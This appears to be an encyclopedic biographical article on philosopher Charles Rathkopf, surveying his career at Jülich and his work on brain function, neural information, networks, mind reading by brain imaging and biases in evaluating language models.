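# Charles Rathkopf: career and work in the philosophy of science, mind and artificial intelligence

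## Education, academic posts and the research group at Jülich

Charles Rathkopf is a philosopher of science and mind at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre in western Germany. As of April 2026, Rathkopf was a research associate at the centre's Institute of Neuroscience and Medicine (INM-7), according to *Charles Rathkopf*, a contributor page of the regional research network ABCD-J. When Rathkopf gave a guest lecture at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf in May 2022, HHU (2022) summarised Rathkopf's interests as what minds are, how they evolved and how we can learn about them. Most of the papers address the last of these questions. Rathkopf has asked what it means to say that a brain region has a function, how much information a nerve cell carries, and whether a brain scanner could reveal a thought. More recently, Rathkopf has asked whether a language model that fails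 a test really lacks the ability in question, and what doctors and scientists should do about AI systems that make odd mistakes.

Philosophers of science study how science finds things out. They ask what makes one explanation better than another, when evidence supports a theory, and whether the quantities in a scientific model correspond to anything in nature. Some write about science in general, while others, including Rathkopf, work on problems that arise within a particular science, in his case mostly neuroscience.

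Philosophy of mind asks what mental states such as beliefs, pains and intentions are, and how they relate to brains and behaviour. Much of it concerns ordinary words that are hard to define. Believing that it will rain might consist in having an inner state that represents rain, or in being ready to do things like take an umbrella or cancel a picnic. The choice between these views affects what researchers could hope to find inside a brain or a computer.

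A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of those steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Engineers train the model on very large amounts of text, adjusting its numerical settings so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, so a finished chatbot is no longer purely a predictor of its original training text.

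Language models are one kind of generative model, which is any model that captures the statistical structure of a body of data well enough to produce new examples. These can be images, sounds or molecular structures as well as text. Generative models are usually contrasted with classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as a scan, and estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label y, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A generative model approximates P(x), the distribution of the data themselves, often under some condition such as a written request, and draws new items from it. Rathkopf's interest in these models starts from the fact that an item can fit the distribution very well and still be false.

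### From Virginia to Jülich

Rathkopf took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Virginia. The department's *Recent Dissertations* lists his thesis as *Complex Systems & The New Norms of Scientific Explanation*, supervised by Paul Humphreys and dated 2013. HHU dates the degree to 2014, but the department is probably the better authority, and its separate *Job Placement Record* also gives 2013.

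Humphreys was well suited to supervise the thesis. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists National Science Foundation grants for work on computer simulation, levels of scientific understanding, and emergence, in which a whole system has properties that its parts lack. In November 2012, while Rathkopf was finishing the thesis, Humphreys spoke on testing models of complex systems at a conference in San Diego. From 2017, after Rathkopf had left Virginia, Humphreys also co-directed a Human and Machine Intelligence Group there.

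In 2012, Rathkopf won a fellowship for his thesis from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which funds research in the humanities. The University of Virginia announced it as a twelve-month Mellon/ACLS Dissertation Completion fellowship, and it is presumably the "major" ACLS grant that HHU mentions. The project summary in ACLS's *Charles Andrew Rathkopf* is the clearest short description of the thesis.

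It starts from the difference between reductive and non-reductive explanation. A reductive explanation accounts for what a whole does through the properties of its parts. A non-reductive one stays at a higher level, for instance with the pattern in which the parts interact. Rathkopf held that existing theories of explanation could not identify when the higher-level kind is preferable, and proposed a theory that could. Such a theory was especially needed for complex systems, where the pattern of interaction among many elements often explains more than the elements do individually. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and a full description of the cars' engines would do little to explain why.

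The more contentious part of the project was Rathkopf's reason for thinking that scientists need higher-level explanations. According to the ACLS summary, some explanations ought to stay at the higher level because of the way the world is organised, not because of human limitations. Rathkopf therefore rejected the view that scientists need such explanations only because nobody can keep track of every car. If he is right, the explanation in terms of the jam would be the better one even for a being with unlimited memory and computing power. The summary is too short to include his argument for this position. Rathkopf returned to complex systems in a later article on networks.

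Rathkopf's first major publication, *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science* and examines how neuroscientists assign functions to parts of the nervous system. The Philosophy of Science Association lists it as the 2013 winner of its *Ernest Nagel Early-Career Scholar Essay Award*. The award was apparently once called the "Recent Ph.D. Essay Award", a name that appears in the association's *Awards* and matches HHU's description of a prize for the best article by a recent PhD. The association usually honours one article a year, occasionally two. HHU also credits Rathkopf with a major grant from the National Science Foundation, the US government's agency for funding basic research, but doesn't name the project or year.

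After the doctorate, Rathkopf held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). The University of Virginia records that Rathkopf moved in 2015 to a tenure-track job at Iona College in New York, the kind of American post that leads after some years to a decision about permanent employment. Rathkopf stayed at Iona for three years as an assistant professor, then left for the research post at Jülich in Germany. The exact date of the move is uncertain, but it must fall between 2018, when three years at Iona would have ended, and May 2022, when HHU still described the move as recent.

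### The Jülich group and the co-authors

At Jülich, Rathkopf joined the working group "Neuroethics and Ethics of AI". Neuroethics deals with the moral questions raised by brain research and by technologies that measure or alter the brain. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Neuroethics and Ethics in AI* describes the group's work as covering the ethics of neuroscientific research, the conditions for using new technologies acceptably, and principles for developing and applying AI. The group also works on philosophy of mind and philosophy of science, including how findings in cognitive science should change traditional ideas of what human beings are. It uses both philosophical and empirical methods. Rathkopf's own papers are mostly theoretical, though those on medical AI also address ethics.

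The group coordinates three projects with outside funding:

- FRAIM, on an ethical framework for AI in neuromedicine. Its full title begins "Beyond mere performance", a fair hint that its members do not think accuracy alone settles whether a hospital should use a system.
- DUMFE, on the dual use and misuse of research results. Research has a dual use when others could turn it to military, intelligence, terrorist or criminal purposes. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for the project, and one result was a 2025 guideline for the committees that review security-relevant research, as a publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, shows.
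- AI-PHCA, on AI in preventive health care for children and adolescents. The tools in question are smartphone apps and web applications, and the project examines them from an ethical, legal and social perspective.

The group also runs a series of talks, which it announces in Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Philosophy of Technology in Jülich*. The series focuses on AI, neuromedicine and their overlap, but the organisers interpret these topics broadly. One programme had talks on game-like features in health apps, on autonomy and brain devices sold directly to consumers, on moral AI and language models, and on social media and mental health.

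Bert Heinrichs leads the group and is also professor of ethics and applied ethics at the University of Bonn. He held both posts in April 2026, according to ABCD-J's *Bert Heinrichs*. His research projects, listed in the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs*, extend well beyond AI. One concerns neural organoids, three-dimensional brain models that scientists grow from stem cells to study conditions such as autism and Alzheimer's disease. Another is a hub that connects neuroethics researchers across Germany. Heinrichs wrote *Learning to Live with Strange Error* with Rathkopf, about AI mistakes unlike those a human would make.

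Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, a different philosopher with the same surname, also works at Jülich and is also affiliated with RWTH Aachen University. PhilPeople lists Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's specialities as normative ethics, the philosophy of cognitive science and research ethics. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs wrote a German introduction to neuroethics (2019) and argued in a 2022 article that talk of responsibility obscures the moral problems of AI more than it helps with them. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and Rathkopf both list the article *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* among their publications.

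*Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), a volume that Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs edited with Birgit Beck and Orsolya Friedrich, includes a chapter by Rathkopf on brain-computer interfaces, devices that translate brain activity into commands for a machine. Rathkopf argues, in the abstract on PhilPeople, that for moral blame we should treat such a device as we treat other tools, however complex. He considers it confused to require that we find out whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly before we blame the user. On this approach, if a user injured a bystander, we would presumably ask the same questions we ask about a crane operator after an accident, such as what the operator knew about the machine and how much care they took.

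Rathkopf's main co-author from outside Jülich is Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence and cognitive science. They wrote about human-centred bias in judging what language models can do. In 2025 the American Philosophical Association gave Millière its AI2050 prize for an early-career researcher, according to Philosophy News' *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners*.

### The turn to artificial intelligence

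Rathkopf seems to have begun publishing on AI around 2023. The articles that PhilPeople lists from 2013 to 2020 are about brains, networks, evolution and culture, and include a review of Daniel Dennett's book on how minds evolved. The mind-reading article, which first appeared in 2022, falls between the two subjects because it is about what a technology could extract from a brain. The first article in the list with artificial intelligence in its title is the one on strange error, which the University of Bonn dates to 2023 and which came out in a 2024 issue of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. The papers on language models and on hallucination in generative AI followed. Philosophy journals are slow to publish, so his interest in AI must be somewhat older than 2023, but his published work on it all seems to come after the move to Jülich.

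Rathkopf has kept writing on other topics. A 2024 article in the journal *Argumentation* is about argument maps, diagrams that show which claims in an argument support or oppose which others. Such maps represent some arguments much better than others, and Rathkopf wanted people to be able to tell in advance when a map will help. Rathkopf identifies four properties that make the maps useful for evaluating arguments, then discusses four types of argument that are hard to map well: mathematical arguments, analogies between the logical forms of two arguments, accusations that someone has used a word in two senses, and *reductio ad absurdum*, where one assumes a claim in order to derive an absurdity from it. The *reductio* may be hard to map because the person making the argument does not believe the starting claim, yet on a simple map that claim appears in a box like any other premise.

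*Merely virtual virtue?*, which both Rathkopf and Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs list as their work, is forthcoming in *Philosophical Psychology*. It criticizes the idea that virtual reality is an "empathy machine", which lets users learn something morally important about the life of someone unlike themselves by taking on that person's body. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that virtual reality changes a user's psychological orientation radically, but think that misleading metaphors have shaped most descriptions of the change. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the empathy claim assumes that using an avatar, a digital body under the user's control, produces experiences similar enough to the other person's for empathy to grow. This is a strong assumption, because someone who spends ten minutes in the avatar of a homeless person sees a street from a new position but knows throughout that they can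 take the headset off.

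## Early papers on brain function, neural information and networks

Neuroscientists often assign functions to parts of the brain, such as producing speech or recognising faces. In *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, Rathkopf (2013) argued that no brain area has a behavioural task as its principal function. He used this claim to explain why no region is for the tennis forehand, which is hard to explain even though nobody thinks such a region exists. Other explanations could be that the forehand is too specific, or too remote from anything that natural selection favoured. If he is right, his argument also casts doubt on assigning brain areas many functions that sound more scientific than the forehand.

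### Functions tied to tasks

In task-bound functional analysis, researchers describe what a brain part does by naming its contribution to a particular task. Rathkopf's definition has two conditions. First, the description of the function must refer essentially to a behavioural task from a type of experiment in which researchers manipulate certain features of the environment. Second, researchers must ascribe the function to an area they have identified by its anatomy. Otherwise, they could define the area as whatever performs the function, and no experiment could show that the area does something else.

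His main example is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in memory. By 1984 one specialist could list 20 theories of its exact function, and more followed. The theory that it maps space came from experiments in which animals had to remember the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water. The theory that it inhibits behaviour came from rats with damage to part of the hippocampus, which failed to keep still when there was danger. Each theory fits the experiments that led to it, but data from other kinds of experiment barely bear on it. Yet the hippocampus has an intricate layered anatomy found nowhere else in the mammalian brain, and it has changed so little in evolution that some researchers thought a macaque's could replace a human's. These facts suggest that it has a specific function.

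Rathkopf accepted task-bound analysis where scientists already know what a system does and want to find out how it does it. But he argued that a task-bound function cannot explain the structure of a brain area in the way that myelin's function explains its structure. Anatomists had long known that myelin, a fatty sheath, covers some nerve fibres, with gaps at intervals. In 1949 Huxley and Stämpfli showed that this arrangement makes signals travel faster, which explained both the gaps and the insulating material.

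If each area has only one genuine function, the theories of the hippocampus contradict one another, and none can be uniquely true, because each covers only a narrow range of what the area contributes. If an area instead performs different functions in different circumstances, the theories no longer conflict, but every new type of experiment yields a new function, and there is no limit to the experiments people can invent. Any finite list of functions would be false as soon as a new experiment added another. A list of arbitrary length would also lack the compactness that made the discovery about myelin so illuminating, though Rathkopf admitted that compactness is hard to quantify.

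One might object that even if a structure has endlessly many functions, one of them could still explain it. People use screwdrivers to open paint tins, but driving screws still explains a screwdriver's shape. Rathkopf could reply that we know which use explains the shape of a screwdriver, whereas task-bound analysis gives no way to identify the corresponding function of the hippocampus.

The article answers two other objections. The first is that scientists could avoid the endless list by describing functions more abstractly, such as "sequence prediction". But some theorists ascribe almost exactly that function to the whole brain, so it can't explain what is peculiar to the hippocampus. Similarly, nobody explains the shape of one antibody by saying that antibodies support the immune system. The second objection is that the argument proves too much, because a gene's function also depends on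 whether we consider its effects on the cell nucleus or on the whole nervous system, yet biologists explain genes by their functions. Rathkopf replied that the number of biological pathways from a gene to its effects is finite, while the number of tasks is limited only by experimenters' imagination.

His alternative has to meet three demands. First, a function should be able to operate across many tasks. Second, it should be able to do so across broad domains such as attention and language. For example, area 7 of the parietal lobe was active in studies of attention, imagery and several kinds of memory, and researchers in each field usually interpreted the activity in their own terms. Third, it must be possible to describe the function without mentioning behaviour. Here Rathkopf relied on Marcus Raichle's work on the resting brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. Demanding activity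 raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%, so most of what the brain does seems to serve internal needs.

Rathkopf therefore proposed that functional claims should take the form "the function of brain area A is to transform signal S in manner W", where W is a mathematical function. The fine anatomy of the area determines W. The description of S can include where the signal comes from and where it goes, so two areas with the same local anatomy may still have different functions. His example is a 2005 theory on which the hippocampus associates patterns too dissimilar for other regions to link. That capacity depends on structural features such as how densely the cells connect, and it is described without reference to any task. Rathkopf presented this as a rough, partly speculative sketch. He thought that scientists can assign functions to particular brain areas, but he expected those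 functions to be surprising.

### How much information a neuron carries

If brain areas transform signals, it is natural to ask how much a signal conveys. Neuroscientists do put numbers on this. They say, for instance, that a neuron called H1 in the visual system of the blowfly transmits 81 bits per second. The underlying quantity is mutual information, which measures in bits how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a stimulus S and a neuron's response R:

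I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

H(S), the entropy of the stimulus, is the average uncertainty about which stimulus will occur. It is the sum of p(s) × log₂(1/p(s)) over all the stimuli. H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the response.

Suppose a neuron responds differently to each of eight equally likely stimuli and never makes a mistake. Its response reduces the uncertainty about the stimulus from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to zero, so the neuron carries 3 bits. If an experimenter tests the same neuron with only two of those stimuli, again equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the neuron carries 1 bit. Only the experimenter's choice of stimuli has changed. This might suggest that the number describes the experiment, or the experimenter's uncertainty, more than it describes the neuron.

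The scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King wrote that the information a signal communicates depends on what the receiver already knows, and called the resulting subjectivity "deeply unsettling". In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* (2017), Rathkopf agreed that it would be unsettling, but thought that they had taken human communication too literally as a model. If a politician picks at random from four prepared speeches, the speechwriter gets exactly 2 bits from the opening words and the rest of the audience gets much more. That difference depends on what the listeners know, but a neuron's signals do not go to anyone who knows things.

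In Rathkopf's view, the quantity of information in a signal depends on a downstream receiver mechanism's capacity to use it. He gives the example of a simple nocturnal animal whose surroundings are bright half the time, dusky a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. A perceptual neuron has a separate state for each condition, and a motor neuron responds to those states by controlling movement. The mutual information between the light and the perceptual neuron is 1.5 bits. But if the motor neuron cannot distinguish the "dusk" state from the "dark" state, the two should count as one, which gives 1 bit. Rathkopf calls the unused part an "idle correlation". It is real, and even causal, but nothing in the animal uses it. The direction of the hair on your head also correlates with the wind, but no mechanism in you uses this correlation. Crickets, however, have leg hairs that move with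 air currents, and their nervous systems use the movement to detect predators.

This also helps with the neuron measured at 3 bits and then 1, because the experimenter's choice of stimuli can be correct or incorrect, depending on what later mechanisms do with the neuron's signals. Researchers often calculate the same quantity the other way round, as H(R) − H(R|S). They estimate the second term by repeating one stimulus and measuring how much the response still varies, then subtract that variation as noise. The subtraction makes sense only if the neuron's function is to signal changes in that kind of stimulus.

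Experiments with lesions show that H1, a neuron in the fly, tracks horizontal motion across the visual field. Each eye has only one such neuron, and its connections lead quickly to the part of the flight motor that turns the fly sideways. Researchers can therefore tell that H1's signals have arrived when the fly steers accurately. Rathkopf concludes that estimates of the information H1 carries are reasonably objective, because they are relative to a mechanism that scientists can identify and observe. Where a neuron has several functions that experimenters cannot separate, he expects no single estimate to be final.

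He conceded that, in one coherent sense, the nocturnal animal's neuron still carries 1.5 bits, so the dispute is partly about which quantity is useful to biology. His solution also makes the objectivity of information depend on the objectivity of functions, and the 2013 article had shown how easily claims about function go wrong. *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity* (2021) instead accepts that the notion of information in the sciences of mind and brain depends on minds. It maintains that descriptions in terms of information can still be explanatory, and that dependence on how normal receivers respond is objective enough. This position avoids having to settle each neuron's function, but it keeps the reference to minds that Rathkopf wanted to remove.

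### Information, meaning and neural codes

In *What kind of information is brain information?* (2020), Rathkopf asked how these quantities relate to meaning. Philosophers usually distinguish Shannon information, the statistical kind measured in bits, from semantic information, which reports a fact or gives an instruction. Rathkopf accepts only half of the view that whole brains use semantic information while single neurons carry only statistical information. He agrees that single neurons do not carry semantic information. Behaviour usually results from a great many neurons acting together, so one cell's electrical pulses can rarely be said to convey a particular message. Neurons also lack evolutionary interests of the kind that bacteria have, because most neurons do not divide and form lineages.

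However, he denies that the statistics can be understood without reference to meaning. If Shannon information were mere correlation, it would be almost everywhere in the brain, and a high rate would be no achievement. He also argues that it is not a substance. Two neuroscientists had compared measuring it to measuring blood flow, but blood is still blood when it sits in a blood bank, whereas the amount of information in a signal depends on how the receiver reads it. A photograph of a puppy may contain millions of bits for the modem that downloads it, but only one bit for a terrorist who uses a code hidden in the file to choose between "attack" and "wait".

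Rathkopf takes the statement that a neuron transmits Shannon information to mean that the neuron is part of a system that handles meanings, that the system's abilities depend on how efficiently it uses variation in the states of its parts, and that this efficiency can in principle be measured. A neuron can therefore help an animal represent the world without having a message of its own. Measured efficiencies are sometimes very high. One estimate for an auditory neuron in the frog is 133 bits per second, which is 90% of the possible rate.

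The weak point is the assumption that evolution has tuned neurons in a known way. Researchers often take the stimulus that produces the most mutual information to be the one the neuron evolved to process. This risks some circularity, since they use the measurement to find the function and then use the function to justify the measurement. Lesions and anatomy provide independent evidence of H1's function, but such evidence is harder to obtain for many other neurons. Rathkopf mentions a rival hypothesis, that evolution maximises information per unit of energy, and accepts that current estimates could be wrong.

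The neuroscientist Romain Brette argued against the idea of neural codes in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* and explained the problem further in his reply to commentators. *Neural coding* (Brette 2019) describes how researchers present a stimulus they know about, record activity that correlates with it, and call the relation a code. The animal doesn't have the researchers' knowledge of the stimulus. If we say that its brain "decodes" the activity, we seem to need an inner reader who already knows what the code stands for, and then we have to explain that reader.

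Cao and Rathkopf (2019), in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, accepted that such arguments work against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study. They replied that the arguments do not rule out "modest" codes, which neurons themselves may learn, but added that these will probably explain only a modest amount. Brette cites them to support his point that observers project their own perspective onto the organism. He also rejects a similar proposal from other commentators, who wanted to ask what the brain itself could decode. He objects that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, whereas brains do not turn their activity back into properties of a stimulus. His objection would count against modest codes if learning one meant recovering the stimulus, but it is less damaging if a receiver only has to use the signal, as in Rathkopf's 2017 account.

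### Networks and systems that resist division

Rathkopf's doctoral thesis, *Complex Systems & The New Norms of Scientific Explanation*, argued that two classical kinds of idealisation fail for complex systems. *Network representation and complex systems* (Rathkopf 2015) developed the positive side of the argument, with funding from the National Science Foundation. It appeared in print in 2018, in a special issue of *Synthese* on mechanistic and topological explanations.

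Scientists usually simplify a system with many parts by ignoring most of the detail about which parts interact. This is harmless for an ideal gas, because the interactions are random enough for a single statistical distribution to describe them. In a complex system the pattern of interactions matters, so a network representation preserves it by describing the system as nodes joined by links.

Suppose, for example, that a disease spreads through any contact in a group of six people, each in regular contact with exactly two others. The contacts could form one ring or two separate triangles.

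| | One ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 |
| Contacts in total | 6 | 6 |
| Contacts per person | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a person's two contacts also know each other | 0 | 1 |
| People who can fall ill if one brings in the disease | 6 | 3 |

The number of people, the contacts per person and the behaviour of the disease are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ. Rathkopf calls a quantity a "pattern variable" if fixing those three things does not fix its value. Clustering, shown in the fourth row of the table, is a pattern variable. Network models explain a system's behaviour as a function of such variables, which is what he means when he writes that they "embrace complexity" instead of idealising it away.

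Rathkopf's main scientific example is a 1998 model by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz. They started with a ring of people, each linked to their nearest neighbours, then moved some links at random. A very small number of long-range links sharply reduced the average distance between people, while clustering stayed high. In simulations, much less infectious diseases could then reach half the population. Epidemiologists would normally explain a fast epidemic by the biology of the disease, roughly the ratio of its transmission rate to its recovery rate. Watts and Strogatz instead explain it by the arrangement of contacts. Their explanation cannot predict the course of a particular outbreak, but Rathkopf thinks this is no defect in an explanation of why diseases in general spread quickly through populations connected in this way.

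Rathkopf argues that networks matter most where a system does not divide into parts that scientists can understand separately. Herbert Simon had called a system nearly decomposable if, in the short run, each component behaves almost independently of the others. Rathkopf calls a system non-decomposable if, even in the short run, the behaviour of any component depends on many others. In an epidemic, for example, we can't predict what will happen in one cluster of friends by looking at that cluster alone, because the outcome depends immediately on whether the outsiders they meet are ill.

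The drawback is that the scientist has to represent every possible interaction. One study of 8,100 types of protein involved more than 65 million. But a network measure can compress all that detail into one number. Suppose we join the two triangles by a single contact. For nine of the 15 pairs of people, the shortest path now runs across the new link. Its "betweenness", the share of shortest paths that include it, is 9/15, or 60%, higher than for any other link. We need the whole network to calculate this number, even though it describes only one link. Rathkopf's real-world example is traffic in Boston and San Francisco, where researchers predicted congestion on a road better when they considered its position in the street network as well as the demand for the places it leads to.

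Many philosophers of biology think that good explanations describe mechanisms, in which identifiable parts carry out identifiable operations. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel had treated network analysis as an extension of this approach. Rathkopf largely agrees about the systems they discuss, which have five or six components, but argues that mechanistic explanation is impossible where no parts have stable roles of their own. A mechanist could object that we must understand the individual nodes mechanistically before we can draw the network, but Rathkopf replies that, even if so, explaining each component need not explain the whole. We need to know how a virus passes from one person to another to decide what counts as a contact, but that knowledge does not tell us how far the arrangement of contacts will let it spread.

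Pessoa (2024) argues that basic network models have significant limitations when applied to complex biological systems. Rathkopf had already thought network explanations most promising where the nodes are obvious, as with people or road junctions. He noted that in neuroscience the choice of nodes is often controversial, so his case is stronger for epidemics and traffic than for brains.

### Dennett and Heyes on the evolution of minds

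In 2017 Rathkopf reviewed Daniel Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which combines a theory of how the human mind evolved with a theory of how culture evolved. Dennett defends the idea of memes, units of culture that spread from person to person somewhat as genes spread through a population. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Rathkopf found that the book uses a broader notion of memes than earlier work did and allows almost every important feature of natural selection to vary. Presumably the worry is that such a flexible notion of selection would apply to culture almost regardless of how culture works.

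Rathkopf and Dennett then wrote *Mending wall* (2019), a commentary on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019). Heyes argues that distinctively human mental mechanisms such as imitation and language come from cultural rather than genetic evolution. She uses reading as her model case because writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved genetically. Rathkopf and Dennett questioned her account of selective social learning, which means learning from some individuals in preference to others. Heyes divides it into a common kind that works by general association and a rare kind in which people think about whom to learn from. Rathkopf and Dennett argued that this division cannot explain everything she uses it to explain, and sketched a framework that allows for additional strategies.

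## Attributing thoughts to brains and language models

A brain scan might reveal what someone is thinking about even if nobody knows what the scanned region does. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) suggest in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* that learning about brain function may be harder than learning to read minds. Rathkopf wrote the article with two of his Jülich colleagues, and it appeared in print in 2023.

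Scientific journals had been using the term "mind reading" for some years without defining it, so enthusiasts and sceptics could not say what evidence would settle their dispute. The article offers an explication, an account of what a concept ought to mean given why people care about it. Normally we learn the details of other people's thoughts only when they speak, write or sign, using symbols whose meanings depend on convention. Rathkopf and his co-authors think mind reading fascinates people mainly because it would bypass those symbols. They consider the threat to privacy less central, since the equipment is too cumbersome to use secretly.

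### What counts as reading a mind

In a typical decoding experiment, a scanner measures activity at many sites in the brain. If we treat each site as one dimension, the pattern of activity at a given moment is a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers label each point with what the participant was seeing, such as "face" or "house", and a learning algorithm finds boundaries between the groups of points. Researchers then test whether the algorithm can predict the labels of new points.

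Rathkopf and colleagues say that such an experiment is mind reading if it meets four conditions:

- The researchers discern mental content.
- They discern it from a prediction about some property of the experimental condition, such as which picture the participant saw.
- During testing, the prediction does not exploit conventional symbols that the participant produces intentionally.
- The algorithm that computes the prediction takes only neural data as input.

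The third condition excludes some cases that involve brain imaging. Suppose a paralysed patient agrees with a doctor to count backwards from 100 for "yes" and to imagine a lake for "no". Counting raises activity in a language area, so the doctor can read the answer from a brain scan. The condition excludes this case because the patient is using brain activity as an agreed code to communicate. The fourth condition excludes algorithms that also use behaviour, such as how quickly someone presses a button.

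The article's test case is a simple experiment modelled on one that James Haxby's team published in 2001. Participants look at faces and houses, and the algorithm identifies which they saw with more than 90% accuracy. The experiment meets all four conditions, so the article concludes that neuroscientists had already been reading minds for twenty years.

Two neuroscientists, Frank Tong and Michael Pratte, had called experiments like this mere "brain reading". They thought mind reading should decode information that is fundamentally private and that an observer could not get by glancing at the picture. Rathkopf and his co-authors reply that no experiment could confirm that it had decoded fundamentally private information correctly, and that any threshold for how hard the observer's guess must be would be arbitrary. The second reply is weaker than it looks. Someone with a full head of hair is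 clearly not bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. The face and house experiment could likewise fall clearly short of mind reading.

This matters less because the second stage of the analysis replaces the yes-or-no question with four dimensions of proficiency. Granularity is how finely an experiment distinguishes between thoughts. Generalizability is how far the test data can differ from the training data. The other two are independence from the stimulus and independence from background knowledge. Accuracy is excluded because some experiments have already reached its upper limit and because comparing it only makes sense within one experimental design.

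We can apply both stages to a 2016 experiment by Alexander Huth and colleagues. Participants watched two hours of film clips while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers labelled the objects and actions in each second of film by hand, and a model learned to associate patterns of brain activity with 1,705 labels. Participants then watched different films, and the model generated labels from their brain activity. The experiment seems to meet all four conditions, since the participants only had to watch and the model worked from neural recordings.

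The film model has far higher granularity than the two-label experiment, and it generalizes to new films. It does badly on independence from the stimulus, because it recovers what is on the screen rather than, say, a daydream. Its independence from background knowledge is also limited. The labels overlap in meaning, so a model that treated them separately might rate "station wagon" as more probable than "car", which cannot be right, since every station wagon is a car. The team prevented this by building in relations between words from WordNet, a lexical database. The article illustrates why such help matters with a hypothetical case in which programmers also give the model a list of the cars in the films and their colours. If the model then correctly labelled a car as blue, its success would depend more on the list than on the viewer's brain.

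In other experiments, what researchers decode from brain activity depends less on the stimulus. In another 2016 study, participants wore cameras around their necks for three weeks. Weeks later, researchers could tell almost perfectly from brain activity whether a photograph came from the participant's own camera or someone else's. The difference lay in the participant's memory, not in anything visible in the pictures, yet the researchers still knew the correct answers.

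The article predicts piecemeal progress and argues that no technology will be able to reconstruct every possible thought with high accuracy. However many options an experiment distinguishes, someone can have a more complex thought that falls between them. For example, a person who sees a chair might think "that's a chair" or "that's a Barcelona chair", or might add who designed it and when.

### Decoding and theories of belief

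Most of these experiments decode what people see or remember. Beliefs raise a further problem, because philosophers disagree about whether a belief is something a scanner could find. Representationalists think a belief is an inner state that represents something, and some, like Jerry Fodor, take these states to be sentences in a language of thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anti-representationalists deny this, and many of them identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions, such as readiness to act in certain ways.

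In the abstract HHU published for his May 2022 talk in Düsseldorf, Rathkopf argued that anti-representationalist theories strongly constrain which kinds of thought anyone could decode, even in principle. The abstract does not explain why, but presumably it is because a disposition covers many situations that are not happening during the scan. A scanner might detect that someone is now thinking about rain, but no brain state at that moment has to represent a standing belief.

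Rathkopf also planned to assess whether this difference could help us decide between the theories. If researchers could reliably decode beliefs that people were not currently thinking about, across many subjects and tasks, that would favour representationalism. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the scanner might be too coarse. Rathkopf's work on language models also deals with how to interpret a failed test.

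### What a failed test shows

Researchers often assess language models with large collections of tests. The 2023 paper *Beyond the Imitation Game* introduced one of the best known, BIG-bench, which hundreds of people helped to build. A database of computer science authors lists Rathkopf as a co-author of the paper but does not identify his contribution.

A test measures performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success. Competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or panic and fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argued in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers warn that a language model may succeed without understanding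 but rarely consider that it may fail despite being competent.

The workshop paper described two biases, which it called Type-I and Type-II anthropocentrism. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) gave them more descriptive names in the journal version, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. They call the first "auxiliary oversight", the tendency to assume that a model that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. The assumption is wrong if the failure was caused by an auxiliary factor, something incidental to the competence. For example, an animal may fail to remove a mark that it sees on itself in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark, not because it can't recognise itself.

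**Task demands.** The paper's main example is grammar. Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to the agreement between a subject and its verb. We could show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Or we could skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Both begin with "every child", so that part makes no difference, and the comparison depends on the rest:

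P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

against

P(have | every child) × P(studied | every child have)

If, for example, the first line is 0.04 × 0.001 and the second is 0.002 × 0.002, the grammatical sentence is ten times as probable and the model passes. It might still give the wrong number when we ask it directly, because it must also follow an instruction, judge the sentences explicitly and match each one to its number.

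Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods across models of different sizes and several datasets, and found that comparing probabilities directly often gave better results. Millière and Rathkopf agree with them that explicit judgement is an auxiliary demand here. It lowers performance, which makes it a real demand, and it is auxiliary because the ability to judge sentences explicitly is conceptually independent of the ability to track grammar, just as most people who speak a language well have never had to explain its rules.

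Unequal task demands can also distort comparisons with humans. In one study, people outperformed language models on grammatical agreement across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

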